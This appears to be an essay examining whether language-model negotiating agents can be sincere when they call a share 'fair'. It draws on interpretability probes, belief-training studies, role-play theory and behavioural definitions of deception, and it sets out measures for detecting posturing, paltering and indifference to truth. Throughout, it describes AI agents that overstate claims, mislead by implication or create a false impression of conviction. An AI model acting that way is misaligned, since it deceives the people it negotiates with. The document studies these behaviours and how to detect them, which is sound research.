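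An experimenter can check whether an agent's fairness claims are coherent without deciding what either firm deserves. If the agent believes that 62 out of 100 is fair for firm A, it should believe that 38 is fair for firm B. If it says 45 for firm B when asked separately, its two answers add up to 107. But even perfectly coherent answers could describe someone else's view, such as the client's.

To test for use, researchers change the internal pattern that marks a statement as true and see whether the model's behavior changes. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model internally marks "umbrellas keep people dry" as true and recommends taking one in the rain. If researchers changed the marking to false and the model then recommended a newspaper instead, the marking had been guiding its advice. An experimenter could likewise look for the internal marking of "70 is fair" and reverse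 it. If the agent then claimed less and accepted less, the judgment was guiding both. If it accepted less but still claimed 70, its public claim did not depend on its judgment of fairness, as one would expect of a posturer.

### What models know about assertion

It would be odd to call a speaker sincere if it couldn't see the connection between asserting something and believing it. Philosophers often illustrate this connection with Moore's paradox, named after G. E. Moore. A sentence such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The negotiating version would be "70 is only fair, but I don't believe it is".

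Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open models from three families on such sentences. Overall, the models rated the sentences less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than outright contradictions, as people do.

The researchers then kept the same sentence but had a fictional student called Robin read the first half aloud from a worksheet and add the second half as her own comment. Reading aloud doesn't commit her to believing the words, so the sentence should no longer seem odd. The models' acceptance of it rose by 53 percentage points when they reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. For ordinary sentences the rises were only 6 and 15 points, so most of the change came from Robin reading the first half aloud instead of asserting it.

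Zheng and colleagues also asked each model what Robin would say in 12 situations and, separately, which situation she was probably in given what she said. Most models predicted that she would say what she believed, even when her evidence contradicted it. If she had proof that a glass walkway was safe but didn't believe it, they expected her to call it unsafe.

A consistent listener would use the same expectations in reverse, but the models often didn't. Depending on the model family, they accepted 27% to 58% of the situations in which, by their own account, Robin would never have said the paradoxical sentence when they reasoned first, and 2% to 34% when they didn't. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and did not work it out from what a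 speaker must believe.

These were judgments about Robin and not about the models' own claims, so they can't show whether any model asserts only what it believes. A model could know the rule and still break it. The mismatch matters more when an agent is interpreting another's claim. To interpret a claim to 70, the agent has to judge whether a counterpart that thought 50 was fair would also have claimed 70, and the models didn't reliably make this kind of inference.

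### Putting a belief into a model

Researchers can also train a belief into a model and check whether its behaviour follows. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with ten open models in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. The beliefs were about whether the self is worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable, not about fairness. Each belief was trained with about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, and the reactions almost never named the belief.

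The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire in which each question had six possible replies, one for each belief. On types of question that the training had not covered, the models chose the reply matching their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. The training also affected unrelated tasks. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained to see themselves as incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained to see themselves as capable.

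The training also affected bargaining. The table shows the difference in percentage points between the negative and positive versions of each belief, across five sets of trained models.

| Beliefs compared | Share claimed in a negotiation | Unfavourable divisions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Worthless against worthy | −0.7 to −1.9 | −0.2 to −18.5 |
| Unlovable against lovable | −1.0 to +0.8 | −1.1 to −13.9 |
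| Incapable against capable | −0.7 to −2.0 | −18.0 to −26.1 |

Models trained to see themselves as worthless claimed only slightly less than those trained to see themselves as worthy. At most, the difference would lower a claim of 70 to about 68. Wu and colleagues had expected beliefs about worth to have the largest effect on claims, but beliefs about competence had a larger effect in two of the five sets.

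The acceptance results point the other way. Someone who thinks they deserve less should claim less and accept less. These models claimed slightly less but rejected unfavourable divisions more often. A single belief about what the model deserves can't easily explain both results. A general negativity that lowers claims and makes offers look worse would explain them better, and several other behaviours in the study changed with the tone of the belief regardless of its content.

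The study does bear on the sceptic's demand for stability. Wu and colleagues had trained the models to answer as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When they tested the models with a standard assistant prompt or no system prompt, 44% to 88% of the shift in questionnaire answers remained. So a model can carry a belief-like pattern from one role to another. But the researchers did not test long conversations or contrary evidence. The pattern also depended surprisingly little on the situation, whereas a negotiator's belief about fairness should depend on who contributed what. In one model, the shift fell from over 20 points to about 6 after the researchers subtracted the model's preference for each reply when the prompt was just "Say something".

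Wu and colleagues use "belief" to mean a pattern of responses that functions as a belief should, and make no claim about experience. Most negotiating agents get their role from a prompt rather than from training. In 14 of 16 cases, a prompt describing the belief reproduced the main effects on behaviour, which suggests that instructions can sometimes have the same effects as training.

### Who is speaking

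Even if there are beliefs somewhere in the system, it isn't obvious whose beliefs determine whether the agent is sincere. A trained model produces the agent's words while playing a negotiator who speaks for a firm.

Suppose the speaker is the underlying model. In the negotiation tournament, one model bargained for every entrant, so it could have told one agent that 70 was fair for firm A and another that 62 was fair for firm B. It can't coherently believe both. The neutral share of 50, which it would name if it had no side, is the nearest thing it has to a view of its own. The whole gap of 20 between the claim of 70 and the neutral 50 would then count as insincerity, and self-serving conviction would be impossible by definition.

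*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. The character's beliefs can then differ from anything the underlying model would say in another role. If the character is the speaker, its claim should be compared with the believed share of 62, which makes the overstatement 8.

However, the character may not be fully formed. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a language model need not have settled on an object. If it is asked to reveal its object several times from the same point in the game, it may name a different one each time, always consistent with its earlier answers. Similarly, a negotiator that has claimed 70 might not have a share it believes is fair until someone asks for one.

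Shanahan and colleagues point out that generating an answer repeatedly can help distinguish a falsehood a model has in effect learned from one it is making up on the spot, since made-up answers tend to vary. An experimenter can apply this to fairness by generating the private answer 20 times from the same point in the negotiation. Answers all close to 62 would suggest that the character had a view, while answers scattered between 40 and 80 would suggest that it was inventing one each time.

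The agent could also be an advocate. Eriksson discusses the philosopher Richard Moran's example of a student in an oral exam who gives the causes of the American Civil War as the lectures presented them, without being convinced. Moran calls the student insincere. Eriksson thinks the question of sincerity doesn't arise, because the teacher wants to know whether the student understood the lectures, and neither of them treats the answers as statements of what the student believes. Lawyers arguing for clients are in much the same position. If both firms understand their agents this way, "70 is only fair" means roughly "here is the case for 70", and there is no overstatement to measure.

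An advocate can still lie about facts, such as how many parts the firm supplied. If the other side treats an agent's fairness claims as advocacy, it learns nothing from them about how hard the agent will hold out. So an agent that gets better terms because the other side thinks it believes those claims can't excuse itself by saying that nobody expected it to mean what it said.

Finally, an agent may be a spokesperson for its owner. People usually judge a press officer's statement by the employer's views, not the press officer's. If the owner of firm A thinks 65 is fair, the claim of 70 overstates the owner's view by 5, regardless of any view the model has. An experimenter can learn the owner's view by asking.

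### Defining belief by what the agent does

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) defines belief and deception by behaviour, which avoids the question of what goes on inside a model. Roughly, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would act differently if it observed that the claim was false.

An experimenter could apply this to the joint sale by running three copies of the negotiation. One would be unchanged. In the other two, the agent's owner would privately pass on a trusted expert's opinion, which would be that 70 is fair in one copy and that 50 is fair in the other. If the agent accepted the same offers in the unchanged copy as in the 70 copy, but accepted lower offers in the 50 copy, it would be acting as though 70 were fair. If it behaved identically in all three, its behavior would not depend on what was fair, and it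 would have no belief about fairness in this sense. The owner's message would have to avoid changing the agent's goals, because an agent might read an expert's opinion as an instruction.

In Ward and colleagues' account, an agent deceives someone by intentionally causing them to believe something false that the agent doesn't believe. This definition is hard to apply to the claim that 70 is fair, because nobody can show that claim to be false. But the claim may also lead the listener to believe that the speaker is convinced and will refuse anything much lower, and this belief can be false. Roughly, the agent intends to create the belief if doing so is part of its reason for making the claim. If it stopped mentioning fairness once it learned that the other side already thought it was convinced, that would be evidence of intent.

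An agent that has no view about fairness can still deceive under this definition, because the deceiver doesn't have to believe the opposite of what it gets the listener to believe.

### Indifference to the truth

In *On Bullshit* (2005), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a speaker who is neither sincere nor lying. He argued that liars pay attention to the truth because they want to lead people away from it, while bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true. A posturing agent resembles the liar, since it has a fair share in mind and claims more. A bullshitting agent would write "only fair" because the phrase suits the moment.

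An agent that is indifferent to whether its claim is true is not being honest, even if the claim happens to be right. *Honesty and the Truth* defends the view that an honest act must aim at expressing the truth. The same indifference can also affect how people form beliefs. *Epistemically exploitative bullshit* describes people who knowingly accept weak evidence for what they want to believe, such as a committed conservative who demands more fact-checking from CNN than from Fox News. A negotiator that checked every argument for 50 but accepted the first one it found for 70 would be doing the same.

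Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measure this kind of indifference in *Machine Bullshit*. They compare a model's claims with how likely it considers them to be true, and calculate an index of 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between the two. An honest model's claims match its beliefs and a consistent liar's claims contradict them, so both score close to 0. A model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs scores close to 1.

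The researchers found that training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly, made models' claims more indifferent to the truth. Prompting models to reason step by step increased two forms of bullshit, empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). The study tested beliefs about facts, so the results don't show how often fairness claims are indifferent to the truth, but the index can be adapted. The following example uses two invented agents, each negotiating four disputes.

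| Dispute | Believed share (both agents) | Posturer claims | Indifferent agent claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 48 | 68 |
| 2 | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| 3 | 60 | 68 | 58 |
| 4 | 70 | 78 | 68 |

Both agents overstate by 8 on average, so average overstatement alone would not distinguish them. The posturer scores 0 on the index because its claims rise with its beliefs (correlation 1), while the indifferent agent scores 1 because its claims are unrelated to its beliefs (correlation 0). A listener who knew the posturer's habit could subtract 8 to recover its real view, but could learn nothing about the indifferent agent's beliefs from its claims.

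The index requires that, in every dispute, the agent believes some share is fair. An agent with no view at all is more deeply indifferent, and no correlation will reveal this. The evidence would be private answers that vary widely when the experimenter repeats the question, and offers and refusals that don't depend on any of those answers.

### Workable senses of sincerity

Sincerity is well defined for a language-model negotiator only after someone has specified who is speaking and what state of mind the words are supposed to express. For the other party in a single negotiation, it is most useful to treat the character in that conversation as the speaker and to define its beliefs by their effects on what the agent does. An owner or a regulator may have good reason to choose differently.

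| Sense | What it requires | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the role | While negotiating, the agent treats the share it claims as fair | It awards less to a stranger in the same position, or nothing it does depends on what is fair |
| Honest self-description | The agent claims what it takes its own view to be | It names a lower share in its trace or private answer |
| Lasting approval | The agent approves of the same rule for everyone | It rejects the rule when it represents the side that would lose by it |
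| Open communication | The agent wants the listener to learn its view, and has good grounds for it | It misleads by implication, or considers only its own side's arguments |
| Consistency of the whole model | The model calls the same split fair whichever side it represents | It favours each side in turn |
| Speaking for the owner | The owner considers the claimed share fair | The owner names a lower share when asked |
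| Open advocacy | Both sides understand the claim as an argument and not as anyone's belief | The agent gains by letting the other side mistake it for conviction |
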